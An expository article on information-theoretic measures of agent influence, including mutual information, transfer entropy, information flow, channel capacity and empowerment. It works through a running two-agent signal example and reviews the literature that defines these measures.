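# Potential and realized influence of one agent over another

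## One agent's influence on another: what is measured

The influence of one agent over another is the difference that the first agent's actions make to what later happens to the second. The agents may be animals, people, robots or programs. Information theory provides two measures of this influence, both in bits. Realized influence is the information that the first agent's actions carry about the second agent's future under the policies now in use. Transfer entropy, which measures how much one process helps to predict another, is a measure of this kind. Potential influence is the maximum of that information over all the policies the first agent could adopt. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel.

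Suppose that at each step, agent A sends agent B a signal of 0 or 1, and B's next state matches the signal 90% of the time. Only 2% of A's signals are 1s. How much does A influence B?

Someone who watches the pair for a week would probably conclude that A hardly influences B. B is in state 0 most of the time, and about 84% of its visits to state 1 are caused by noise after A sends 0. Knowing A's signal does little to help predict B's state. But the wiring lets A raise the chance that B ends up in state 1 from 10% to 90% at any step by sending 1 instead of 0.

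Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can affect its own later sensor readings, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They described it as what the agent could do in principle, which in general differs from the change it actually makes. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) similarly distinguish the influence that a person working alongside a robot could exercise from the influence that the person's behaviour does generate.

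### States, policies and channels

A state describes the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the modeller chooses. Here $s$ is the state at the start, $X$ is the signal A sends, and $Y$ is B's next state.

A policy is an agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The policy $\pi(x \mid s)$ gives the probability of action $x$ in state $s$. In the example, A's policy is to choose zero 98% of the time and one 2% of the time.

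A channel is the set of probabilities $p(y \mid x, s)$ that each action $x$ of one agent leads to each later state $y$ of the other, from a given starting state $s$. In the example, the channel is a table with four cells.

| | B's next state is 0 | B's next state is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A sends 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A sends 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

This table doesn't include A's policy, but it may well reflect B's. In the model that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, both agents act at once and the next state depends on both actions, so they obtain the person's channel by averaging over the robot's actions under its policy. Similarly, the 0.9 above could reflect a faulty wire or B's policy of going along with A most of the time.

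The horizon is the number of time steps over which influence is measured, which is one here. For longer horizons, *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) treats a sequence of $n$ actions as a single action and leaves the other definitions unchanged. But the number of sequences grows quickly with $n$. Two signals over five steps give 32 sequences.

### Three values for one channel

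Entropy is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. We write $h(p)$ for the entropy of an outcome with two possibilities, whose probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$.

Mutual information is how many bits, on average, knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

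$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, once $X$ is known. Applied to the example, the formula needs two numbers, and the second is the same for every policy. Whichever signal A sends, B's state then differs from it with probability 0.1, so

$$H(Y \mid X) = h(0.1) = 0.1 \times 3.322 + 0.9 \times 0.152 = 0.469 \text{ bits}.$$

A's policy does change $H(Y)$, because it changes how often B ends up in state 1. When A sends 1 in 2% of cases, the probability that B ends up in state 1 is $0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1 = 0.116$. The entropy is then $h(0.116) = 0.116 \times 3.108 + 0.884 \times 0.178 = 0.518$ bits, and subtracting 0.469 leaves 0.049. The same steps give the values when A never sends 1 and when it sends each signal half the time.

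| A sends 1 | B's next state is 1 | $H(Y)$ | $H(Y \mid X)$ | $I(X;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 10% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| in 2% of cases | 11.6% | 0.518 | 0.469 | 0.049 |
| in half of cases | 50% | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

No policy does better than the last row, since the entropy of a two-valued outcome cannot exceed 1 bit. Roweis's lecture notes *Channel Capacity* (2005) derive the general result that a channel of this type that flips the signal with probability $f$ has a maximum mutual information of $1 - h(f)$, which the sender reaches by using the two inputs equally often. The notes also clarify the difference between the last two rows by pointing out that mutual information depends on the channel and on how often the sender uses each input, and that the sender can change only the second.

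The 0.049 deserves a closer look, because it is an average over A's signals and the two signals contribute very unequally. Mutual information can also be written as

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_x \pi(x) \sum_y p(y \mid x)\log_2\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)},$$

where the inner sum is the contribution of one particular signal. For a 0 it comes to about 0.002 bits, since a 0 is what everyone expected anyway. For a 1 it is about 2.35 bits. Weighting these by 0.98 and 0.02 gives back 0.049, nearly all of it from the rare signal. So the low figure does not mean that A's 1s are weak. They have a strong effect on B, and A seldom sends them.

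In the first row, A influences B in the ordinary sense even though the mutual information is zero. A always sends 0, and B is in state 0 nine times out of ten. If A always sent 1, B would be in state 0 only one time in ten. The mutual information is zero because A's signal never varies, so B's state has no variation in the signal to reflect. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this point about their measure of realized influence, which counts the variation in a person's actions that reaches the outcome, but not the actions themselves.

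The rows can differ even when the outcome of every action is certain. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks all 100 equally often, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (a nat is roughly 1.44 bits). If it picks the last action half the time, the mutual information is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit. Weighting all actions equally therefore misses most of the influence the agent could have through the last action, even though equal weighting seems neutral.

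### Conditioning and intervention

So far the starting state has stayed fixed in the background. When it varies, the right quantity is conditional mutual information, the information two variables share once a third is known:

$$I(X;Y \mid S) = H(Y \mid S) - H(Y \mid X, S).$$

Conditional mutual information can differ sharply from unconditional mutual information. Suppose that A sends each of two signals half the time, and that a fair coin, tossed before each step, decides whether B tends to match A's signal or do the opposite, with 90% reliability either way. Someone who never sees the coin finds that B matches A half the time and computes 0 bits. Someone who sees it computes 0.531 bits for either result, and therefore 0.531 bits on average. In *Empowerment*, a survey of that measure, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) warn that an agent's capacity can likewise vanish when the calculation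 pools different situations and reappear when it treats each one separately.

A second problem is that mutual information is symmetric. $I(X;Y)$ equals $I(Y;X)$, so we cannot tell from it alone whether A influences B, B influences A, or something else influences both. Suppose the wire between the agents is cut and both respond to the same bell, which sounds in half of all steps. A sends 1 exactly when it hears the bell, and B responds correctly 90% of the time. The mutual information between A's signal and B's state is again 0.531 bits, even though A has no influence over B.

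Intervention distinguishes the two cases. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Salge and colleagues, who take the idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, mark an intervened variable with a hat and build the channel from $p(y \mid \hat{x})$, the distribution of $Y$ when someone has set $X$ to $x$. With the bell, setting A's signal by hand doesn't change B, so both rows of the channel are identical and the influence is zero under any policy. With the wire, B follows the signal. According to them, records of past behaviour can replace the experiment if one can rule out both a common cause and any effect of $Y$ on $X$.

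Records have another weakness in the running example if A has only ever sent 0, because they then contain no case from the channel's second row. To find out what a 1 does, somebody would have to either make A send a 1 or study the wiring.

Intervention does not settle which of the two answers is right. An experimenter could set A's signals by hand, still send a 1 in only 2% of cases, and get 0.049 bits, although the number would now clearly reflect causation. Whether a number reflects causation is a separate question from which policy it assumes, and anyone defining a measure of influence has to decide both.

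Either 0.049 or 0.531 could be used to describe the power A has over B. The case for 0.049 is that it describes these two agents as they are. A's policy is as much a fact about the world as the wire, and an A that will never send more than the occasional 1 may not be much of a threat or a help to B. The case for 0.531 is that people usually take power to mean what someone could do, and A could switch to the other signal tomorrow without any change to the wire or to B. This second argument assumes that A is free to switch. Salge and colleagues are explicit that the maximum assumes an agent free to act, whatever strategy it in fact follows, but the channel does not show whether a given A has that freedom. The choice of measure matters most when A always sends 0, because the two values are then 0 and 0.531, as far apart as this channel allows.

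### What a bit of influence means

In a world without noise, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. One bit therefore means two possible outcomes, and each additional bit doubles that number. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on an open grid that can stay put or move one cell at a time. It can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two, so the maximum is 2.32 bits for one step and 3.70 bits for two.

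With noise, the count is no longer always a whole number. Jung and colleagues describe an effective number of successor states, calculated by raising 2 to the value in bits. For A and B this gives about 1.44 outcomes at the maximum, 1.03 under the 2% policy and exactly 1 when A always sends 0. A cannot bring about 1.44 outcomes in a single step, so the figure is easier to interpret over many steps. By Shannon's theorem, a thousand independent uses of the channel could carry a message of nearly 531 bits, with few errors, to anyone who can read B's states.

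Two outcomes count as different only if the chosen description of the state distinguishes them. On the same grid, Klyubin and colleagues placed a box that the agent can push. If the agent's sensor doesn't register the box, its empowerment over five steps is 5.93 bits wherever it stands. If the sensor also registers the box's position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, even though the agent's moves and the physics are the same. Measuring influence over another agent, B, involves a similar choice about whether B's state includes only its location, for example, or also its savings and health. This choice can change the result as much as the choice of policy does.

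Measuring influence in bits ignores whether an effect is large, welcome or harmful. Whether state 1 means that a lamp in B's room is on or that B is dead, the channel has the same four entries and A's influence is at most 0.531 bits. Klyubin and colleagues consider it the main advantage of information theory that it ignores the "meaning" of actions and states, because the same formula then works for any agent and any task. But this is a serious omission when judging the power one agent holds over another. The mutual information also stays the same under all three of A's policies if the wire is reversed, so that B goes to the opposite state nine times out of ten, although an A that did not know of the reversal would now mostly get the opposite of what it wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a similar case with a person who has one of two goals. 90% of the time, one interface delivers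 the goal the person is pursuing, and a second interface is identical except that it swaps the two results. The outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal with either interface, even though the person never gets that goal with the second.

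## Realized influence: transfer entropy and related measures

As a measure of A's influence on B, mutual information doesn't account for time, and it includes every match between the two agents, even those that B's own habits would have produced anyway. Schreiber's *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) proposed transfer entropy for processes that run over many steps. It measures how much one process's past improves the prediction of another's next state, beyond what the other's own past gives.

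### Transfer entropy and directed information

Let $X_t$ be the signal A sends at step $t$, $Y_t$ B's state at that moment, and $Y_{t+1}$ B's state one step later. A raised $(k)$ stands for the last $k$ values up to step $t$. The transfer entropy from A to B is

$$T_{A\to B} = \sum p\big(y_{t+1}, y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)}\big)\,\log_2\frac{p\big(y_{t+1}\mid y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)}\big)}{p\big(y_{t+1}\mid y_t^{(k)}\big)}.$$

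The fraction compares two forecasts of B's next state. The numerator uses B's last $k$ states and A's last $l$ signals, and the denominator uses only B's last $k$ states. If A's signals add nothing, the forecasts agree and the logarithm is 0. The whole expression is a conditional mutual information, $I(X_t^{(l)};Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t^{(k)})$, that conditions only on B's recent past.

In the running example, if A picks each signal independently of everything before, B's past does not help predict its next state. The transfer entropy from A to B therefore equals the one-step mutual information, which is 0.049 bits if A sends a 1 in 2% of steps and 0.531 bits if it sends a 1 in half of them. The transfer entropy from B to A is 0.

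Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a simulated row of 100 numbers. Each number updates from its own last value and its left-hand neighbour's, so influence can only run to the right. Transfer entropy to the left stayed at zero, within error, at every coupling strength. Mutual information with a one-step lag was positive in both directions over part of the range of coupling strengths. At one coupling strength, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbours then shared 1 bit of mutual information but had a transfer entropy of 0. Schreiber considered 0 the correct result because no information is exchanged when the values only repeat.

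The information theorist James Massey had introduced a close relative ten years earlier, in *Causality, Feedback and Directed Information* (1990). Directed information is information summed forward in time from actions to states, so that feedback from states to actions does not count as influence. Over $n$ steps, in the notation used here, it is

$$I(A\to B) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(X_1,\dots,X_t\,;\,Y_{t+1}\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_t).$$

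Each term conditions on all of B's states since the start and uses only the signals A has sent so far. Suppose B's state is a fresh coin toss at every step and A repeats B's current state as its signal. Over five steps, A's five signals and B's five later states share 4 bits, all because A copies B. The directed information from A to B is 0, because nothing A has sent helps to predict the next toss.

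*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) points out that directed information is essentially a sum of transfer entropies. It has the same flaws. In the running example with 2% of 1s, the directed information over five steps is about 0.24 bits.

### A reward for influence

Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned a measure of this kind into a training signal. Besides what it earns from its task, agent A receives a bonus for actions that shift the probabilities of B's action. Let $y$ now stand for B's action. With one other agent, the bonus for action $x$ in state $s$ is

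$$c(x,s) = \sum_y p(y\mid x,s)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x,s)}{\sum_{x'}\pi(x'\mid s)\,p(y\mid x',s)}.$$

The numerator is how B responds to what A did. The denominator is how B would respond on average to the things A might have done instead, weighted by how often A's policy $\pi$ chooses each of them. It therefore equals $p(y\mid s)$, the probability of B's action when nobody knows A's. Averaging the bonus over A's own choices gives

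$$\sum_x \pi(x\mid s)\,c(x,s) = \sum_x \pi(x\mid s)\sum_y p(y\mid x,s)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x,s)}{p(y\mid s)} = I(X;Y\mid s),$$

which is the mutual information between the two agents' actions in that state. A further average over states gives the conditional mutual information, which Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, write in the same form.

If B's action copies A's signal 90% of the time and A sends a 1 in 2% of cases, the bonus is about 2.35 bits for a 1 and 0.002 bits for a 0. Weighted by how often A sends each signal, these average to the 0.049 bits. As A sends more 1s, the bonus for a 1 falls and the bonus for a 0 rises, until both are 0.531 bits when A uses the signals equally. So with this channel, an agent that learned from this bonus alone would end up using both signals equally. The bonus measures A's influence under its present policy, but learning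 from it changes that policy.

### Two agents that copy each other

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, credit Ay and Polani with a simple case in which transfer entropy misses an influence completely. Suppose that fair coin flips set the first states of A and B, and that each agent then copies the other's previous state at every step. The table shows one run without intervention, and the same run with A set to 1 at step 3.

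| Step | A | B | A, if set to 1 at step 3 | B, if A is set to 1 at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A's state alone determines B's next state. Changing A at step 3 changes B at step 4 and again at step 6. But B's state also always equals its own state two steps earlier, because A copies B's value and B then copies it back. Anyone who has B's record can therefore predict B perfectly without looking at A, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 0. By the same argument, it is 0 from B to A.

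The result depends on how much of B's past the calculation includes. With $k=1$, B's present state doesn't help predict its next one, and the transfer entropy is 1 bit, as it should be. With $k=2$ or more, it drops to 0. But a longer history ought to improve the measure, because conditioning on B's past is meant to remove whatever that past explains. Directed information always uses the full history. In this example it totals 1 bit however long the run, all of it from the first step, when B's history is still too short to predict the next state from.

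With a little noise, the transfer entropy is no longer exactly 0, but Janzing and colleagues argue that its size is still wrong. If each copy fails 10% of the time, B's next state differs from A's present state in 10% of steps and from B's own state two steps earlier in 18% (when exactly one of the two copies fails). The transfer entropy is then $h(0.18)-h(0.1)$, or 0.211 bits. The mutual information between A's state and B's next state is 0.531 bits, and Janzing and colleagues would take that as the strength of the influence, since A's state is the only cause.

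| Each copy fails | Transfer entropy from A to B | Mutual information of A's state and B's next state |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.211 | 0.531 |
| 1% of the time | 0.060 | 0.919 |
| never | 0 | 1 |

The more faithfully B follows A, the lower the transfer entropy from A to B. The same problem arises with coupled oscillators. When two of them synchronize, transfer entropy vanishes in both directions, according to *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015), so it can detect the coupling only while they are not synchronized.

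Schreiber's repeating row of numbers was much the same case, and he accepted the 0. He was right for the purpose of forecasting B, because A's state doesn't help a forecaster who already has B's record. But the 0 would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know what would happen to B if A acted differently.

### When the bit belongs to both agents

Transfer entropy can also overstate A's influence. In what is essentially an example from James and colleagues, A tosses a fair coin to choose each signal, and B changes its state when it receives a 1 and keeps it when it receives a 0. B's next state is then the exclusive-or of A's signal and B's present state, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match.

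| A's signal | B's present state | B's next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit, because B's past alone doesn't help predict its next state, and adding A's signal makes the prediction certain. But A's signal alone doesn't help either until B's past is added, so the same calculation in the other order would attribute the bit to B. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from A's signal and B's past together, and that transfer entropy wrongly attributes it to A.

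They explain the error with a scheme that splits what two sources reveal about an outcome into four parts. Each source has some unique information, $U_A$ and $U_B$. Redundant information $R$ is available from either source, and synergistic information $S$ only from both at once. Conditioning on B's past removes the redundant part but adds the synergistic one, so that

$$T_{A\to B} = U_A + S.$$

In the exclusive-or example, $S$ is 1 bit and the other parts are 0. In the example of the two copying agents, A's state and B's past hold the same bit, so $R$ is 1 bit, and conditioning removes it. James and colleagues think $U_A$ alone might be a good measure of flow, but note that there was not yet a widely accepted way to calculate it.

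The measured influence can depend on which other sources the calculation conditions on. They also consider a third process whose next state is the exclusive-or of two independent coin tosses, one from each of the other two processes. The transfer entropy from either source to the third process is 0, although reversing either toss always reverses the outcome. Also conditioning on the other source raises it to 1 bit.

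In *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*, Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2025) suggest calculating the information under every possible choice of conditioning variables and keeping the lowest value. With fair coins, each source then scores 0 and the pair scores 1 bit, which seems reasonable. But the scores also depend on how often the agents choose each input value. If one input is 1 in 80% of cases and the other stays fair, the fair input scores 0.28 bits on its own, though the rule has not changed. The information that the biased input adds to the fair one falls from 1 bit to 0.72, the entropy of the biased input.

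In assessing A's power over B, what A can see matters more than which agent is credited with the influence. If A sees B's present state, it can put B in whichever state it chooses by sending a 1 when B needs to change and a 0 when it doesn't. Without seeing B's state, A can only decide whether B changes, so if B is equally likely to be in either state now, it will be equally likely to be in either state next, whatever A sends.

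### A common cause that nobody recorded

If B responds one step after A in the earlier example of the two agents with the cut wire and the bell, the transfer entropy from A to B is 0.531 bits, even though A cannot affect B. A's signal helps to predict B's next response because it shows whether the bell has just sounded. B's own past doesn't help, since earlier bells don't help to predict the next one. If B responded before A, the same bell would produce a transfer entropy from B to A.

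In recordings from a sleeping patient with sleep apnea, Schreiber found more transfer entropy from heart rate to breathing than in the other direction, but he noted that something outside the recordings could be driving both. Del Tatto, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem in *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems*. They computed transfer entropy between two variables, leaving out a third that drove both. The results suggested that the first variable had a long-lasting effect on the second. When they reset the first variable by hand, the second responded, but for a much shorter time than the transfer entropy had suggested.

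If somebody has recorded the bell, Schreiber's remedy is to condition on it as well. The transfer entropy from A to B then falls to 0, since A's signal adds no information to the bell. Now suppose the wire is intact, and B ignores the bell and follows A's signal 90% of the time. A still sends 1 exactly when it hears the bell, so conditioning on the bell gives 0 here too, despite A's influence on B. Janzing and colleagues make this objection to conditional mutual information in general. If one cause is a copy of another, conditioning on the original hides the copy's effect, however strong it is. Transfer entropy is therefore the same for a cut wire and a working wire, whether or not we condition on the bell.

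### Information flow

Ay and Polani's answer is to define the measure by interventions. Their information flow from A to B, while somebody holds other variables at $s$, is

$$I(X\to Y\mid \hat s) = \sum_x p(x\mid \hat s)\sum_y p(y\mid \hat x,\hat s)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid \hat x,\hat s)}{\sum_{x'} p(x'\mid \hat s)\,p(y\mid \hat x',\hat s)},$$

which they then average over $s$. As before, a hat marks a value that somebody has set from outside. Calculating it takes three steps. Set the other variables to $s$ and note how often A then chooses each action, which gives $p(x\mid\hat s)$. Set A's action to each possible $x$ by hand and note how B's probabilities change. Then combine the results with the usual formula for mutual information.

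*A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2022) shows that transfer entropy and information flow are both conditional mutual information, calculated from different probabilities. Transfer entropy uses the probabilities in the records, while information flow uses those of the experiment. In the bell example, if the experiment sets only A's signal and lets the bell ring as usual, the information flow is 0 bits with the wire cut and 0.531 bits with it intact. For the two copying agents, the flow is 1 bit in each direction.

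No calculation on observed data alone could replace intervention. Ay and Polani show why with two systems. In both, A and a third agent C copy the same coin toss. In the first system, B copies A. In the second, B copies A if A and C agree and tosses its own coin if they differ. Because A and C always agree, the two systems produce exactly the same data. But if somebody holds C's state fixed, the information flow from A to B is 1 bit in the first system and only about 0.31 bits in the second.

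Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, argue that predictive transfer and causal effect are both useful measures but that people should stop treating them as the same thing. Predictive transfer is how much knowing the source helps to predict the destination, while causal effect is how much changing the source would alter the destination. They compared the two on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. All the cells update at once by the same rule, which sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule they used, rule 54, most of the row cycles through a repeating background pattern, and small disturbances called gliders travel across it.

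The average information flow from each cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.523 bits. The average transfer entropy, with a history of 16 steps, was only 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when also conditioned on the neighbour on the other side. Most of the gap comes from the background, where transfer entropy is nearly zero because a cell is almost perfectly predictable from its own past. Information flow is about as high in the background as in the gliders, because a change to one cell would still change the next. Transfer entropy is high in the gliders, which researchers have long regarded as the automaton's way of carrying information. Lizier and Prokopenko consider both results correct.

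When the history was cut to a single step, the transfer entropy conditioned on the other neighbour rose to 0.521 bits, almost the same as the information flow. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend this version as the best substitute when intervention is impossible, provided the calculation includes B's real causes and only those past states of B that affect its next one. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because the causes are usually what one is trying to find. The measure can also fail if important combinations of states never occur. For example, if a short circuit starts a fire only near flammable material, transfer entropy cannot reveal the link when the two never appear together in the records without some other trigger for the fire. Missing combinations also make information flow harder to calculate from records. Lizier and Prokopenko needed the automaton's rule to confirm by information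 flow that a cell two places away has no direct effect, but they could calculate from the records alone that the transfer entropy conditioned on the other nearby cells was 0.

Power concerns what would change if A acted differently, so causal effect is the relevant idea of the two. Neither a high nor a low transfer entropy shows whether A has any power over B.

### How often each action counts

Intervening removes the effect of the bell, but we still have to choose how often to set each action, as the running example showed. In the formula for information flow, this choice is the weight $p(x\mid\hat s)$, which Ay and Polani take from A's own behaviour.

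Janzing and colleagues call mutual information the factual influence and its maximum over all weights the potential influence. They prefer the factual influence because the maximum can depend heavily on actions that A has rarely or never taken, and there is little data on what those actions would do. This is a good reason for a statistician with a fixed set of records, but a much weaker one for someone who can run the experiment or read the wiring diagram, or who is worried about those rare actions.

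### An agent that always acts the same way

Suppose that in state $s$, A always takes the action $x^*$. Then $\pi(x^*\mid s)=1$, and B's average response in that state is simply its response to $x^*$:

$$\sum_{x'}\pi(x'\mid s)\,p(y\mid x',s) = p(y\mid x^*,s).$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is 1 for every outcome, so the measure is 0. This is true of the reward of Jaques and colleagues and of information flow with $s$ imposed. It is also true of transfer entropy and directed information if the past they condition on reveals everything A's choice depends on. When A follows the bell and the wire works, transfer entropy is 0.531 bits only because the calculation leaves out the bell.

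More generally, $I(X;Y\mid s)$ cannot exceed $H(X\mid s)$, the entropy of A's own choice. If A sends a 1 in 2% of cases, that entropy is 0.14 bits, so the mutual information is at most 0.14 bits even if the wire is perfect and B always obeys.

The limit is particularly odd when A's behaviour is predictable because A is good at controlling B, as in this example adapted from Janzing and colleagues. Before each step, a fair coin flip puts B in state 0 or 1. A sees the state and sends a signal. As before, B changes state on a 1 and stays put on a 0. A wants B to end up in state 0, so it sends the signal that matches B's current state, with occasional mistakes.

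| A's mistakes | B ends up in state 0 | Information flow from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| half the time | 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.469 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.081 |
| none | 100% | 0 |

The flow falls as A's control improves, from one bit when A acts at random to zero when A always puts B where it wants. The transfer entropy, conditioned on B's present state, has the same values.

Janzing and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this. They imagine cutting the wire and feeding B signals drawn at random, in the same overall proportions as A's, and then measure how far B's behaviour departs from what it was. In this example B would end up in state 0 only half the time, and the measure is 1 bit in every row. But this works only because A still sends both signals, one in each of B's states. If A sent 0 in every state, the random signals would all be 0 as well, so cutting the wire would change nothing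 and the measure would also be 0, even though a single 1 from A would always change B's state.

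## Potential influence: channel capacity and its relation to empowerment

Channel capacity is the maximum of the mutual information over all the weights that A could give its actions, instead of the value under the weights A now uses. For A's action $X$ and B's next state $Y$, starting from state $s$, this is

$$C(s)=\max_{\pi(x\mid s)} I(X;Y\mid s).$$

As before, the channel $p(y\mid\hat x,s)$ comes from intervention. Its capacity in the running example is 0.531 bits. Unlike mutual information, capacity has a direction. Klyubin and colleagues explain that the definition assumes complete control over the input, so A's capacity to affect B and B's capacity to affect A are calculated separately.

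A new action doesn't increase A's potential influence if it only repeats the effect of an old one. Klyubin and colleagues note that an agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same perceived result has no control at all. If A had a third signal to which B responded exactly as it does to a 0, the capacity would still be 0.531 bits. The capacity would also stay the same if the third signal put B in each state with equal probability, because the best policy would never use that signal. An extra action can't lower the capacity, because A can choose never to use it.

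### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When every action has one certain outcome, it is enough to count the outcomes. With noise, the usual method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. Each round shifts weight towards the actions whose effects differ most from the average effect. In the form that Salge and colleagues give, it works like this:

1. Give every action a starting weight $p(x)$ above zero.
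2. For each action, calculate how far its outcomes depart from the average outcome under the present weights:

$$d(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x,s)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x,s)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p(y\mid x',s)}.$$

3. Multiply each weight by $2^{d(x)}$, then divide by the total so that the weights again add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x)=\frac{p(x)\,2^{d(x)}}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,2^{d(x')}}.$$

4. Repeat until the mutual information, $\sum_x p(x)\,d(x)$, hardly changes.

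Suppose we start from A's actual policy, with a weight of 0.02 on signal 1. The departures $d$ are the two contributions calculated earlier, about 2.35 bits for a 1 and 0.002 bits for a 0. The factors are then $2^{2.346}=5.08$ and $2^{0.002}=1.001$, and the new weight of signal 1 is

$$\frac{0.02\times 5.08}{0.02\times 5.08+0.98\times 1.001}=\frac{0.102}{1.083}=0.094.$$

One round raises the probability of a 1 from 2% to 9.4% and the mutual information from 0.049 to 0.200 bits. Further rounds bring both close to their limits.

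| Round | Weight of signal 1 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.020 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.404 | 0.514 |
| 4 | 0.465 | 0.529 |
| limit | 0.500 | 0.531 |

The weights stop changing when every action still in use has the same $d$, because their weights then grow by the same factor. Here that happens at equal weights, where $d$ is 0.531 bits for both signals. Salge and colleagues write the factor as $e^{d}$, which is correct if $d$ is in nats. Using $e^{d}$ with $d$ in bits gives 0.175 in the first round instead of 0.094.

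The starting weights must all be positive because the algorithm updates each weight by multiplying it, so a weight of zero stays zero. If A has never sent a 1 and we start from its actual policy, the weight on 1 stays at zero and the algorithm returns 0 bits. Salge and colleagues suggest starting with equal weights, which are already optimal in this example.

The algorithm needs the whole channel, including the rows for actions that A never takes. Over longer horizons it needs a row for every sequence of actions, and an agent with five actions has nearly ten million sequences over ten steps. For larger problems, researchers therefore approximate the capacity, for example by calculating it from a random sample of the sequences.

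### From capacity to empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues applied channel capacity to a single agent and its surroundings. Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings. Let $X^n$ be A's next $n$ actions and $Z_A$ what A's sensors read after the last of them. A's empowerment in state $s$ is then

$$E_A(s)=\max_{p(x^n)} I(X^n;Z_A\mid s).$$

They wanted a general goal for animals and robots that a designer wouldn't have to rewrite for each task. Their examples were status among chimpanzees, money among people and mobility in board games, which are all worth having before one knows what to use them for. They summed up their advice as keeping one's options open.

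In one of their experiments, an agent moved around a maze of 100 cells. Its empowerment over ten steps ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, which corresponds to roughly 23 to 85 reachable cells. Empowerment tended to be highest in the cells with the shortest average distance to all the others, although nobody had told the agent that being central was useful. They suggest assuming that once a predator has eaten an agent, all of that agent's actions have the same effect. Its empowerment is then zero, so an agent that seeks empowerment avoids predators without a separate rule about death.

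An agent that changes its environment a great deal but perceives none of the changes has zero empowerment. This makes empowerment suitable as a measure that an animal or robot is meant to calculate for itself, but less suitable for measuring power over someone else, since people can affect others without finding out.

### The cliff

The calculation produces both a value and a maximizing distribution, but an empowered agent doesn't act according to that distribution. Salge and Polani (2017) explain why in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, using the example of a cliff. An agent might prefer to stand where it could jump off, but it would not jump if the fall would break it or force it into a long climb back.

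Suppose an agent at the edge can stay put, step to any of three cells on level ground, or jump. The five outcomes are different, so its empowerment over one step is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. A fence that prevented the jump would reduce this to 2 bits. Without the fence, the maximizing distribution gives each of the five actions a probability of 20%, so an agent that followed it would jump once every five steps on average.

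An agent that seeks empowerment uses the distribution only to score states. In the simplest version, it calculates the empowerment of each state it could reach next and picks the action that leads to the highest value. If there is no way out at the bottom of the cliff, the empowerment there is 0 bits, compared with 2 or more on the level ground. The agent therefore never jumps, even though the option of jumping accounts for 0.32 of its 2.32 bits.

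Noise changes the agent's preference for the edge. If a step to the edge ends in a fall one time in ten, that step is worth at most $0.9\times 2.32=2.09$ bits on average, less than a safe step onto open ground. Salge and Polani note that the agent then keeps slightly away from the edge.

### From one agent's actions to another's sensors

Transfer empowerment is the same calculation with a different receiver. If $Z_B$ is what B's sensors read after A's $n$ actions, A's transfer empowerment over B is

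$$E_{A\to B}(s)=\max_{p(x^n)} I(X^n;Z_B\mid s).$$

In the running example, if B senses its own state, the channel capacity is again 0.531 bits. A variant of this measure uses B's later actions instead of its sensor readings.

Salge and Polani used transfer empowerment as one of three quantities meant to guide a robot that works near a person. They wanted a substitute for the laws in Isaac Asimov's stories, which require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them and protect itself, in that order. Such laws are hard for a robot to apply because it would have to understand words like "harm", whereas it can calculate channel capacities using only a model of who can affect what.

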